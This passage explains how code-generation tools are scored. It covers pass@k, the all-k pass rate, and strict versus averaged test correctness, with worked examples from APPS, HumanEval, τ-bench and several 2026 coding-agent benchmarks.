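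Test results are a much better guide. Descriptions of APPS problems come with three examples of inputs and correct outputs. Chen's team generated 1,000 programs per problem with Codex, kept those that passed the three examples, and calculated pass@k on the remaining programs. They called this filtered pass@k, and the version without selection raw pass@k. The figures are percentages:

| APPS level | Raw pass@1 | Raw pass@100 | Raw pass@1000 | Filtered pass@1 |
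|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14 | 20.20 | 25.02 | 22.78 |
| Interview | 0.14 | 2.04 | 3.70 | 2.64 |
| Competition | 0.02 | 1.05 | 3.23 | 3.04 |

On introductory problems, a program from the filtered set was correct more than five times as often as a random one, and nearly as often as at least one of all 1,000 programs was correct. Filtered pass@1 is closer to SPoC's success rate than to ordinary pass@k, because the program is chosen using public tests and scored on hidden ones. It also reflects the work of writing and running 1,000 programs for every problem, rather than a single attempt.

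Selecting programs by running tests is only as reliable as the tests, and weak tests inflate the pass rate more as k grows. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests and the errors are independent, a tool that produces 32 wrong programs has a 28% chance of getting credit for the problem. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, used pass@32 to measure how much a further round of training improved a model, and later discovered four faults in his own code scorer. For example, it never ran the HumanEval tests, and some of his scripts treated a program that passed more than half of its tests as fully correct. All four faults could only turn failures into passes, and he withheld the affected results.

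Researchers who train models still report pass@k for large k to see whether training has widened the range of problems a model can solve or only made it solve more often the ones it already could. Fetanat cites a 2025 study in which training helped at small k but its advantage shrank as k grew, and another in which prolonged training also helped at large k.

### The all-k pass rate

Pass@k can only rise as k grows, so it flatters a tool that succeeds occasionally. For a customer service agent that handles the same kind of request every day, the more useful number is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced this all-k pass rate, which they write as pass^k. Its estimator comes from the same counting argument. A group of k samples consists entirely of correct programs in C(c, k) of the C(n, k) cases, so:

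**all-k pass rate ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

Of the ten pairs from programs A to E, only AB contains two correct programs, so the all-2 pass rate (pass^2) is 0.10, while pass@2 is 0.70 and pass@1 is 0.40. The notations pass@k and pass^k differ by one character, but their values are easy to tell apart because pass@k is never below pass@1 and pass^k is never above it.

The plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, gives 0.16. It is also biased, but upward, because p^k is convex in p. With a true success rate of 0.4 and batches of five samples, it averages 0.208, while the true value is 0.16. An evaluator who uses plug-in estimates for both measures will understate pass@k and overstate the all-k rate, which makes a tool look more consistent than it is.

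In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database according to a company's rules. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the necessary information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the retail tasks and on all eight attempts in about 25% of them. If every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts in only about 2% of them. GPT-4o handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely, just as Codex did with its programming problems.

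The measure has since spread beyond customer service. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports the all-3 rate alongside pass@3. In one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 31% on all three attempts and 54% on at least one. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides the all-3 rate by pass@1 to measure robustness. This ratio can be misleading, since an agent that always solves the same few tasks and no others scores a perfect 1.

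Coding benchmarks have been slower to adopt it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that SWE-bench and its variants count one attempt per issue. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which mainly studies how much scores vary from run to run, recommends reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound and the all-k rate as a pessimistic one.

Both formulas need at least k attempts per problem, which is expensive for agents. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the distribution of success rates across a benchmark and use it to calculate the all-k rate for any k. With ten attempts per problem, they estimated the all-60 rate with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the plug-in estimate. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, not on code. They recommend the counting formula whenever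 k attempts are available.

### Breadth and consistency in ExpertCrowd-SWE

Current coding agents can rank differently on the two measures. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks in large software projects. Engineers who know the projects wrote the tasks and their unpublished solutions. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task has a weighted list of criteria, and a program earns full credit only if it meets all of them. Some criteria are mandatory, and failing one caps the score. Breaking certain basic rules, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero.

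Seven models made five attempts at each task in the same harness. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. The full-credit results are more revealing:

| Model | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with at least one | Tasks with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
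| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The first column of figures estimates pass@1, and the other two correspond to pass@5 and the all-5 pass rate. The rates are low partly because Vrdoljak's team selected tasks that are hard for current leading models. The last two columns are also noisy because each task had exactly five attempts. Even so, the two leaders clearly differ. Opus fully solved 47 tasks at least once and Astra solved 36, but Opus solved only 9 every time, while Astra solved 15.

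Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus suits a user who can run several attempts and check them, while Astra suits one who needs a single attempt to be right. The advice for the first user is sound if their tests are good enough to identify a working version. That user should choose by pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts they can run. Opus took a median of 80 minutes per attempt and Astra 36, so five attempts in a row would take nearly seven hours with Opus and three hours with Astra.

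The advice for a single attempt is less convincing, because Opus had a slightly higher pass@1, 26.6% to Astra's 23.4%. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a new task succeeds. Astra's consistency matters more to someone who repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of task without checking every result, as in an automated maintenance job. With Astra, one success is stronger evidence that the next attempt will succeed than it is with Opus, so the all-k pass rate is the relevant figure for that user.

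## Averaging the share of tests passed

Pass@k and the all-k pass rate count only programs that pass every test. Averaged correctness also counts programs that pass some of the tests, so it can show differences between tools that solve very few problems. But it is easier to misread, since a program can pass many tests and still be useless.

### The two APPS formulas

Hendrycks and colleagues published formulas for their "test case average" and "strict accuracy". In both, P is the number of problems and C_p is the number of tests for problem p. Each test c consists of an input and the correct output. The value pass(p, c) is 1 if the generated program returns the correct output for that input, and 0 otherwise.

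**test case average = (1/P) × Σ_p [ (1/C_p) × Σ_c pass(p, c) ]**

**strict accuracy = (1/P) × Σ_p [ Π_c pass(p, c) ]**

In the test case average, the inner sum Σ_c counts the tests that the program for problem p passes, and dividing by C_p gives the problem's score. The outer sum Σ_p adds up these scores, and dividing by P gives their mean. Strict accuracy replaces the inner average with a product of ones and zeros, Π_c, which is 0 if any test fails. A program that passes six of seven tests therefore adds 6/7 to the sum for the test case average and nothing to the sum for strict accuracy.

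Strict accuracy can never be higher than the test case average, because every solved problem counts fully in both. The difference between the two scores is partial credit for programs that passed only some of their tests. GPT-Neo had a test case average of 10.15% on APPS and a strict accuracy of 1.12%, so about nine tenths of its average was partial credit. It solved none of the competition problems, so its test case average of 6.54% on them was all partial credit.

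### Averaging over problems or pooling all tests

The test case average gives every problem the same weight, regardless of how many tests it has. An evaluator could instead pool the tests, dividing the number of tests passed across the whole benchmark by the total number of tests. Pooling weights each problem by its number of tests.

Suppose problem A has 100 tests and problem B has 4. One tool solves A and fails every test on B, and another does the reverse:

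| | Problem A | Problem B | Averaged over problems | Pooled | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| Tool 2 | 0 of 100 | 4 of 4 | 50% | 4% | 50% |

Each tool solved one of the two problems, but pooling the tests makes one tool look nearly perfect and the other nearly useless. Pooling would make sense if the number of tests reflected a problem's importance, but that number depends mostly on how many inputs and outputs someone wrote or generated with a program.

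Real test suites are just as uneven. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used agents to generate 248,853 tests for the 200 programs in *ProgramBench*, which a coding agent has to rebuild. The smallest suite has 224 tests and the largest 14,645. If the tests were pooled, the largest suite would determine 5.9% of the score and the smallest 0.09%, whereas each suite determines 0.5% in a mean over programs.

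The mean over problems is the usual choice, but when a benchmark has few problems, a single one can change the mean substantially. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on modernizing existing repositories, averages the pass rates of 21 projects, so each project can change the average by up to 4.8 points. On a small task-management service, three of the four combinations of agent and model passed every test, while Codex with GPT-5.2 passed none. That project accounts for 4.8 of the 17.8 points by which Codex (30.4%) trailed Claude Code with Opus 4.5 (48.2%). Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

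Evaluators also count tests differently. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 9.24 tests per HumanEval problem in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, while Chen and colleagues give 7.7. One line of test code inside a loop, for example, can run a hundred checks, which an evaluator may count as one test or as a hundred. This choice doesn't affect the strict pass rate as long as the same checks run, but it changes the per-problem scores and therefore averaged correctness.

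The number of tests in the denominator can differ between two programs written for the same problem. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which compares coding agents that run one model in different harnesses, reports that on FeatureBench the number of target tests the evaluation software finds can vary with the patch. The comparison therefore uses the share that FeatureBench's own evaluator reports for each patch.

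### What a partial score can mean

A partial score can mean little. In HumanEval/0, the problem about numbers that are closer together than a threshold, the right answer is True for four of the seven tests and False for three, so a function that ignores its input and always returns True scores 4/7, or 57%.

Another faulty function could be almost right. It compares every pair of numbers, but to avoid comparing a number with itself, it skips pairs with equal values instead of pairs with equal positions. It fails only the test in which 2.0 appears twice in the list, and a programmer could fix it by changing one condition.

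| Program for HumanEval/0 | Tests passed | Per-problem score | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns True | 4 of 7 | 57% | no |
| Compares only neighbors in the list | 5 of 7 | 71% | no |
| Compares all pairs but skips equal numbers | 6 of 7 | 86% | no |
| Correct program | 7 of 7 | 100% | yes |

The strict pass rate treats all three faulty programs alike, although one is a single condition away from working. Averaged correctness ranks them sensibly, but it gives more than half of full credit to a program that does no work.

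Guessing scores highest when a problem has few possible answers. If "yes" is the correct output for half of the tests in a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "yes" scores 50%. A constant answer will rarely pass any tests when the correct outputs are long lists or large numbers. APPS includes YES-or-NO problems, so some of GPT-Neo's partial credit may come from programs that always print the same answer. The hand check of its passing programs did not cover programs that passed only some tests.

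A per-problem score can also change completely between attempts. Ouyang and Zhang's team had ChatGPT write five programs for each problem. On 39.63% of HumanEval problems, at least one program passed every test and at least one passed none. A low score on one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the tool is far from solving the problem, at least for models of that time.

### Arguments for partial credit

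Hendrycks and colleagues reported an average because strict accuracy can hide progress, as it does on the competition problems in APPS. The small GPT-2 model, the large GPT-2 model and GPT-Neo all had a strict accuracy of zero on these problems, but their test case averages were 4.37%, 5.05% and 6.54%.

The same problem arose five years later, when Yang and colleagues tested nine much stronger models on the much larger tasks of ProgramBench. None of the models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs, so the team also reported how many tests each model passed and for how many programs it passed at least 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached this mark on 3.0% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never did. Less than a week after the paper's date, co-author Lieret (2026) announced that GPT 5.5 had become the first model to solve a task.

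Long test suites partly explain why strict scores on such benchmarks are so low. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because in practice one fault often breaks many tests. But a longer test suite is generally harder to pass in full, even when the program being rebuilt is no more difficult.

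Hong and colleagues justify partial credit on the grounds that each test in RECUBE exercises a different way of using the file that the model rebuilds. Of the 10,785 tests, 58.7% call the file as other parts of the repository would, and the rest check its internal logic. If eight of the file's ten functions work, the code that calls those eight will run properly, so the share of tests passed has a practical meaning. But the tests are not fully separate, because the model also has to restore the file's import lines. One wrong import can stop Python from loading the file, which fails every test.

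Per-problem scores also make it possible to compare failed attempts with one another. Hong and colleagues asked whether agents did better when they had looked at more of the files that call the missing functions. They included only attempts that passed some but not all tests, which all count as failures under the strict measure. On one of four difficulty levels, agents that had seen more of the calling files passed more tests (a rank correlation of about 0.4 for both models tested). They found no significant relationship on the other three levels or overall, so the benefit may be limited to moderately hard tasks or may be partly due to chance.

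*AixBench* (2022), an early benchmark, prefers the average to pass@k on the grounds that a program passing 90% of its tests is already good enough to help a developer. This is plausible for the function that skips equal numbers, which needs one small change. It is less plausible when the developer doesn't have the tests, because the program looks finished and there are no failing cases to show that something is wrong. The value of a partly working program depends on how easily someone can find the fault, which the share of tests passed does not measure.

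The average can also show gains that are unclear in the strict pass rate. *SpecCoder* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to analyze a problem's requirements before writing code. It reports pass@1 and the mean of the per-problem scores, which it calls AvgPassRatio. On 500 APPS problems, pass@1 rose from 16.6% to 18.6%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. AvgPassRatio rose from 27.1% to 34.6%, and the intervals do not overlap. All four intervals extend about three points in each direction, so averaging did not make the measurement more precise. The gain was clearer in AvgPassRatio because the share of tests passed rose more than the share of problems solved.

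### Arguments against partial credit

Chen and colleagues dropped the average because they saw it as a stopgap for very low scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also considered it temporary, writing that generated programs should eventually pass every test and that later research might report only strict accuracy once models were capable enough. This has largely happened on HumanEval, where pass@k became the standard score. Researchers still use the average because they keep building benchmarks on which models solve almost nothing.

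Yang and colleagues use the share of tests passed but consider it meaningful only for comparing models with one another, because even a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. For instance, a rebuilt database program that loses its data after a restart might fail only a few of several hundred tests. Yang and colleagues also warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of the program that works. A model that passes 80% of the tests has probably done better than one that passes 40%, but it has not necessarily rebuilt 80% of the program.

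One reason for the mismatch is that tests are not spread evenly over a program's functions. If 90 of 100 tests check variations of one command, a program that implements only that command scores 90%. Duplicating a test leaves the strict pass rate unchanged but gives whatever that test checks more weight in the average. Vetto's controls against duplicate tests therefore protect the average score that it reports alongside the share of solved tasks.

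Some benchmarks calculate partial credit but leave it out of the ranking. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks written by experienced engineers, with 1,287 separate criteria. An AI grader judges each criterion after reading and running the agent's work, using test results as evidence. The software also produces a score that weights each criterion by its severity and credits partial progress, but the leaderboard shows only the share of attempts that pass.

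An attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the two most severe categories, which hold 374 of the 1,287 criteria. Heiner and colleagues describe the rule as deliberately strict, because one confident but unsupported claim in an engineer's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest. Unlike the ordinary strict pass rate, the rule does not count a trivial failure as much as a serious one. The agent can miss any number of minor criteria and still pass, but the verdicts depend on someone's advance judgment of which failures are serious. Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in November 2026 with 52.2%.

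### Removing credit for doing nothing

The always-True function earns credit that no user would give it. Benchmark makers can limit such credit by choosing which tests to count, as Yang and colleagues do with their dummy program. *Same Model, Different Harness* counts only fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero. A patch that makes seven of ten such tests pass scores 0.70, although the task remains unsolved. It would score the same if it also broke an existing feature, because the score leaves out tests that passed before the patch. The paper therefore also reports whether the benchmark accepts the whole task as solved.

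Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, keep all the tests and rescale the result. Their benchmark, LEGO-REPO, has 522 tasks. In each one, a system has to rebuild a Python package (a collection of code that other programs can import) from a description of its public functions, and the package's own tests grade the result. Jin's team first runs the tests on an empty package to find the floor, and then on the original code to find the ceiling. The score is the position of the rebuilt package between the two:

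**score = (tests passed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)**

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The floor is above zero for 87 of the 522 tasks. In 52 of these, the empty package passes tests that only check things like a version number or a data file. In another 21, the test software counts skipped or empty tests as passes. In the remaining 14, the tests run helper files that come with the repository.

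Rescaling changes scores most for packages like pandera, where the original code passes 1,807 tests and an empty package passes 1,577. Without rescaling, a system that wrote nothing would score 87%, and a rebuilt version that passed 1,692 tests would score 94%. With rescaling, the rebuilt version would score 50%, because it passed 115 of the 230 tests that depend on the missing code.

The ceiling corrects for tests that even the original code cannot pass under the evaluation's conditions. In a normal installation, the package markupsafe passes 79 tests, but 41 of these need a compiled component that the evaluation setup does not build. Jin and colleagues therefore run the original code through the same steps as the generated code. They also check that the tests ran on the rebuilt files. Before they added this check, 22 packages seemed perfect because the tests ran on an installed copy of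 the original, and one result came to 212% of the ceiling.

GPT-5.6-terra did best of the 13 models that Jin's team tested, with a mean score of 0.318. It scored zero on 41.0% of the tasks and matched the original code on 8.8%. Adding the team's library of reusable components raised the mean to 0.513. Both means weight every task equally. When the team instead weighted each task by the distance between its floor and its ceiling, which in effect pools the tests above the floor, the means fell to 0.270 and 0.464. These results fit Yang and colleagues' advice, since the weighting changed the absolute scores but hardly changed the gain from the library, which was 0.195 with equal weights and 0.194 with the other weighting.

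Rescaling removes only the credit an empty package would get. On HumanEval/0, an empty function returns nothing and passes no tests, so the floor is zero and the always-True function still scores 57%. An evaluator could instead set the floor at the score of the best constant answer, which passes four tests here. The always-True function would then score 0, the neighbor-comparing function 1/3, and the function that skips equal numbers 2/3. But the evaluator would have to find a suitable trivial program for every kind of problem, and a cleverer guess could still score above the floor.

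The method also makes scores coarse when few tests lie between the floor and the ceiling. Jin and colleagues exclude packages with fewer than five such tests, but with five, each test is still worth 20 points, and 41 of their tasks have fewer than 20 such tests.

### Partial credit as a training signal

Developers also use the share of tests passed to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a problem, and training shifts it toward those that earn a higher reward. If the reward required every test to pass, a weak model would almost always get zero and have little to learn from. SpecCoder's reward gives 20% for following the required format, 20% for code that compiles, and 60% for correctness. On easy problems, the correctness score is the share of tests passed. On medium and hard problems, it is the square root of that share, so a program that passes a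 quarter of the tests gets half of the correctness credit.

The square root increases the reward for early progress on hard problems, but also for guessing. If HumanEval/0 were a medium problem in this scheme, a well-formatted always-True function would receive a reward of about 0.85 out of 1. This does limited damage because the training compares programs for the same problem, so the always-True function gains only when the model's other attempts do worse. But if the model never writes a better program for a problem, the training would still push it toward always returning True.

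## Reporting both scores for the same tools

An evaluator who runs the tests one by one can calculate both the strict pass rate and averaged correctness from the same results. Publishing both gives readers more information than publishing either alone, because the gap between them depends on how many tests the failed programs passed.

### Three tools on HumanEval in 2023

*Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer, a tool that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. The researchers gave each tool the signature and docstring of all 164 HumanEval problems and kept one program per problem. They worked by hand, opening the prompts in the Visual Studio Code editor for Copilot and CodeWhisperer and entering them one after another in a single ChatGPT chat.

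These results are out of date because the ChatGPT and CodeWhisperer versions are from January 2023 and current models solve much harder problems. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to code repositories, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new models because scores have reached their ceiling. The 2023 study is still a useful example because it gives both scores for every tool, along with the shares of correct, partly correct and wrong programs.

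The researchers' formulas for the two scores are equivalent to the ones for APPS. What they call "Code Correctness" is the strict pass rate, and "Average Code Correctness" is averaged correctness. The study gives the three middle columns below as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Tool | Passed all tests | Passed some | Passed none | Strict pass rate | Averaged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
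| ChatGPT | 107 | 37 | 20 | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| Copilot | 76 | 38 | 50 | 46.3% | 59.85% |
| CodeWhisperer | 51 | 66 | 47 | 31.1% | 51.95% |

The averages depend on how the researchers treated crashes. They counted a program that raised an error as invalid and scored it 0, even if it would have passed some tests. In one HumanEval problem, a function has to return the larger of two values, each of which can be a number or a number written as text. Copilot's function works for two numbers but crashes when comparing a number with text. Scoring each test separately would probably have given it partial credit. If Copilot's 14 invalid programs had each passed half of their tests, its averaged correctness would have been about 4 points higher, but its strict pass rate would have stayed the same.

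### One name for two scores

Yetiştiren's team use "code correctness" for two different measures. When they describe their method, it is the share of tests that one program passes on one problem. In the formula and the abstract, it is the share of the 164 problems that a tool solved completely. Copilot solved 46.3% of the problems completely, but the researchers mistakenly describe this figure in their discussion as a share of unit tests. The mean share of tests passed was 59.85%.

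Their improvement figures are just as easy to misread. Copilot's strict pass rate rose from 28.7% in an older version to 46.3% in the newer one. The researchers give the improvement as 18% in the abstract, which is the difference in percentage points, and as 62% in the discussion, which is the increase relative to the old score. They then conclude that the new version passed 62% more unit tests, although the figure refers to problems solved.

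Other researchers use different names for the two scores. Hong and colleagues write "strict pass rate" and "average pass rate", and Yang and colleagues write "% Resolved" and "% Tests Passed". *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pass@1 together with AvgPassRatio and describes them as complementary. Whatever the names, only the averaged score gives partial credit to a program that passes nine of its ten tests.

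### How partial credit connects the two scores

The difference between the two scores is the partial credit, so it depends only on how many programs are partly correct and how well they do:

**averaged correctness = strict pass rate + (share of partly correct programs × their mean score)**

Yetiştiren's team do not report the mean score of the partly correct programs, but it follows from the other numbers. Copilot's averaged correctness is 13.5 points higher than its strict pass rate. Partly correct programs made up 23.2% of its output, so their mean score was 13.5/23.2, or 0.58. The same calculation works for the other tools:

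| Tool | Partly correct programs | Their mean score | Partial credit | Partial credit as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22.6% | 0.57 | 12.9 points | 16% |
| Copilot | 23.2% | 0.58 | 13.5 points | 23% |
| CodeWhisperer | 40.2% | 0.52 | 20.9 points | 40% |

As a rough check, the mean of 0.52 for CodeWhisperer's 66 partly correct programs is consistent with the study's breakdown of their scores. Of these programs, 10 scored above 75%, 25 between 50% and 75%, 14 between 25% and 50%, and 17 at most 25%, so their mean must lie between 0.36 and 0.61.

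CodeWhisperer trailed ChatGPT by 34 points on the strict pass rate and 26 on averaged correctness. It trailed Copilot by 15 points on the first measure and 8 on the second. The gaps were smaller on averaged correctness because CodeWhisperer wrote more partly correct programs, 66 compared with 38 for Copilot and 37 for ChatGPT, although its partly correct programs had the lowest mean score of the three tools.

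Yetiştiren's team consider partly correct programs useful because they are often easy to repair. In one of their examples, CodeWhisperer had to check whether two words use the same characters. Its program compared the sorted letters of the two words, which can give the wrong answer when a letter appears more often in one word than in the other, and it scored 57%. In another example, ChatGPT had to find the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given text, and its program scored 20%. Despite their different scores, both programs needed a change to only one line.

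Partial credit can add at most the share of problems a tool leaves unsolved. If a tool solves 97% of a benchmark, its averaged correctness is between 97% and 100%, so reporting it too adds little information. The choice of score therefore matters most on hard benchmarks.

### What changed when the tools were updated

In their 2022 study, Yetistiren and colleagues tested an older version of Copilot on the same problems they used in their 2023 study. For the 2023 study, they added averaged correctness for the older version and compared that version with a newer one, which they tested 13 months later. They also tested CodeWhisperer twice, in November 2022 and January 2023.

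| Tool and version | Passed all tests | Passed some | Passed none | Strict pass rate | Averaged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, older | 47 | 84 | 33 | 28.7% | 53.6% |
| Copilot, newer | 76 | 38 | 50 | 46.3% | 59.9% |
| CodeWhisperer, Nov. 2022 | 40 | 50 | 74 | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| CodeWhisperer, Jan. 2023 | 51 | 66 | 47 | 31.1% | 52.0% |

Copilot's strict pass rate rose by 17.6 points, but its averaged correctness rose by only about 6 because partial credit fell from 24.9 points to 13.5. The number of partly correct programs dropped from 84 to 38, and the increase in their mean score from 0.49 to 0.58 offset only a small part of the resulting loss.

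The new version solved many more problems, but the number of programs that passed no tests also rose from 33 to 50, or from 20.1% of the total to 30.5%. Neither score shows this, because both went up. The researchers noticed that the new version often suggested only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, sometimes on problems it had nearly solved at other times.

Some of the change may be due to chance, since the researchers generated only one program per problem with each version and saw the tools give different answers to the same prompt. The newer Copilot solved 29 more problems than the older one overall but failed 17 of the 47 that the older one had solved, so it must have solved 46 that the older one had failed.

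Copilot's update raised its strict pass rate by 17.6 points, compared with 6.7 for CodeWhisperer's. But CodeWhisperer's update raised averaged correctness more, by 15.5 points compared with about 6 for Copilot's. The old CodeWhisperer had often returned a default value, such as an empty list, zero or False, which usually passed few tests or none. The new version mostly made a real attempt at the problem, so many complete failures became partial ones.

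The researchers write that the new CodeWhisperer got 46 of the 74 completely wrong programs right, but at most 27 of these can have passed every test. The new version solved 51 problems, and the old version had already solved 24 of them. The old version had solved 40 in total, but the new version failed the other 16. The 46 must therefore include programs that improved but still failed some tests. A table of how many problems moved from each category to each other category would have prevented the confusion.

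### Rankings that reverse

The two scores gave different results for the updates but ranked the three 2023 tools in the same order. In other comparisons the order changes, because a tool with a lower strict pass rate has a higher average if it earns enough extra partial credit to make up the difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported an early case in which the two scores ranked models differently. On the 3,000 interview problems in APPS, the larger GPT-2 model solved 0.70% and GPT-Neo 0.57%, but GPT-Neo had the higher test case average. GPT-2's lead in problems solved was four problems, 21 to 17. When each model had five attempts per problem and the best one counted, GPT-2 was ahead on both scores.

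On RECUBE, where a model rebuilds a missing file, Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the entire context in one prompt. The smaller GPT-5 Mini explored the repository as an agent, with extra tools that showed it which files call the missing functions. GPT-5 Mini solved about four more files, which made its strict pass rate 1.2 points higher, but GPT-5 had the higher average because it received more partial credit, 22.9 points against 19.6.

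The reversal on RECUBE comes from the tests that call the rebuilt file as other parts of the repository would. On these tests, GPT-5 Mini led by 1.9 points on the strict pass rate and trailed by 2.1 points on the average score. On the tests of the file's internal logic, GPT-5 led on both scores, though only slightly on the strict pass rate. This pattern fits the extra tools' purpose of helping the agent see how other files use the missing code.

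*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) uses 28 main tasks to measure how reliably language models operate particle physics software. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 20 of them and GPT-4.1 completed 19, but GPT-4.1 had the higher mean score. Its 9 incomplete tasks scored 0.83 on average, while Gemini's 8 scored 0.77. The results table orders the models by mean score, so it lists GPT-4.1 above Gemini.

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal. In each of its 47 tasks, an agent writes a complete browser game. The game must include an interface that lets an evaluator's program set up a situation, make a move and read the game's state. Some checks only look for required patterns in the source code, while others run the game in a browser. Claude Opus 5 solved 24 of the 47 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 21, but GPT-5.6-Sol passed slightly more of the browser checks on average.

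| Benchmark | Tool | Strict pass rate | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, interview level (2021) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | **0.70%** | 9.11% |
| | GPT-Neo | 0.57% | **9.85%** |
| RECUBE (2026) | GPT-5 Mini with extra tools | **38.78%** | 58.39% |
| | GPT-5 | 37.57% | **60.43%** |
| HEPToolBench 1.2 (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | **71.4%** | 93.4% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | **94.5%** |
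| GameASG-Bench (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | **51.1%** | 90.4% |
| | GPT-5.6-Sol | 44.7% | **91.3%** |

All these leads are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence about which tool is better. But they show that two tools with similar strict scores can swap ranks when an evaluator changes the scoring formula. A company that publishes only one score could pick the one on which its tool leads.

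MiniMax-M3 had the largest gap between the two scores in GameASG-Bench. It passed 70.6% of the browser checks on an average task but solved only 7 of the 47 tasks, or 14.9%. Even GPT-6 Astra, which came first on both scores, passed 93.2% of the checks but solved only 26 tasks, or 55.3%.

The two GameASG-Bench scores do not cover the same checks, so the formula that links the scores on HumanEval does not apply. To pass under the strict score, a game must pass every source code check, every browser check of the basic prerequisites and every browser check of a core requirement. The average covers only the browser checks, including optional ones that don't count towards the strict score. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's 47 games failed at least one source code check, so they failed under the strict score, but those source code failures did not lower the model's 93.2% average.

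A failed check can reveal a serious fault even in a game that passes many others. In the restaurant game *Diner Dasher*, players serve customers by dragging with a mouse or a finger. GPT-6 Astra's version passed all the source code checks, prerequisites and optional checks, but dragging did nothing, so players could not serve anyone that way.

### Why 95% of the tests can mean half of the problems

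How many problems a tool solves depends on how its failed tests are spread over its programs. Suppose a tool writes 100 programs, each with ten tests, and passes 95% of all 1,000 tests. It has 50 failed tests, which could be spread in different ways:

| How the 50 failed tests are spread | Programs that pass all ten tests | Averaged correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Five programs fail all ten tests | 95 | 95% |
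| Each test fails independently with a 5% chance | about 60 | about 95% |
| Fifty programs fail one test each | 50 | 95% |

In the middle row, a program passes all ten tests with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. About 32 of the other 40 programs fail exactly one test. The averaged score is the same in every row, but the number of working programs ranges from 50 to 95.

If every problem has m tests and the averaged correctness is A, the strict pass rate is at most A and at least 1 − m × (1 − A), or zero if that is negative. With 20 tests per problem and an average of 95%, the strict pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It would be 36% if test failures were independent.

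Real tests vary in difficulty. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests that a language model had written for coding problems. Most were either easy tests that the majority of programs passed or hard ones that the majority failed. If failures are otherwise independent, unequal difficulty lowers the strict pass rate further. For example, if every program passes the first nine of its ten tests and half the programs fail the tenth, averaged correctness is 95%, but only 50% of the programs are correct.

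Test failures are far from independent. The average HumanEval problem has 7.7 tests. If Copilot's programs had passed each test independently with a probability of 59.85%, only about 2% of them would have passed every test, but 46.3% did. For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 15%, compared with the actual 65.2%. These estimates are rough because the number of tests varies between problems, but that variation can't explain such a large difference. Some problems were easy for a tool and others were too hard, and a program that crashed or was based on a misreading of the task failed most or all of its tests.

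In the 2023 study by Yetiştiren's team, between 23% and 40% of the programs were partly correct. Before their first study, the team had expected a tool either to understand what the user wants or not, so every program would be fully correct or completely wrong. The pass rate and the averaged score would then have been equal.

GameASG-Bench shows the same clustering with current models. An average task has about 7 source code checks, 2 prerequisite checks and 11 core checks that count toward the strict score. Multiplying each model's pass rates over these checks gives the share of tasks it would solve if failures were independent:

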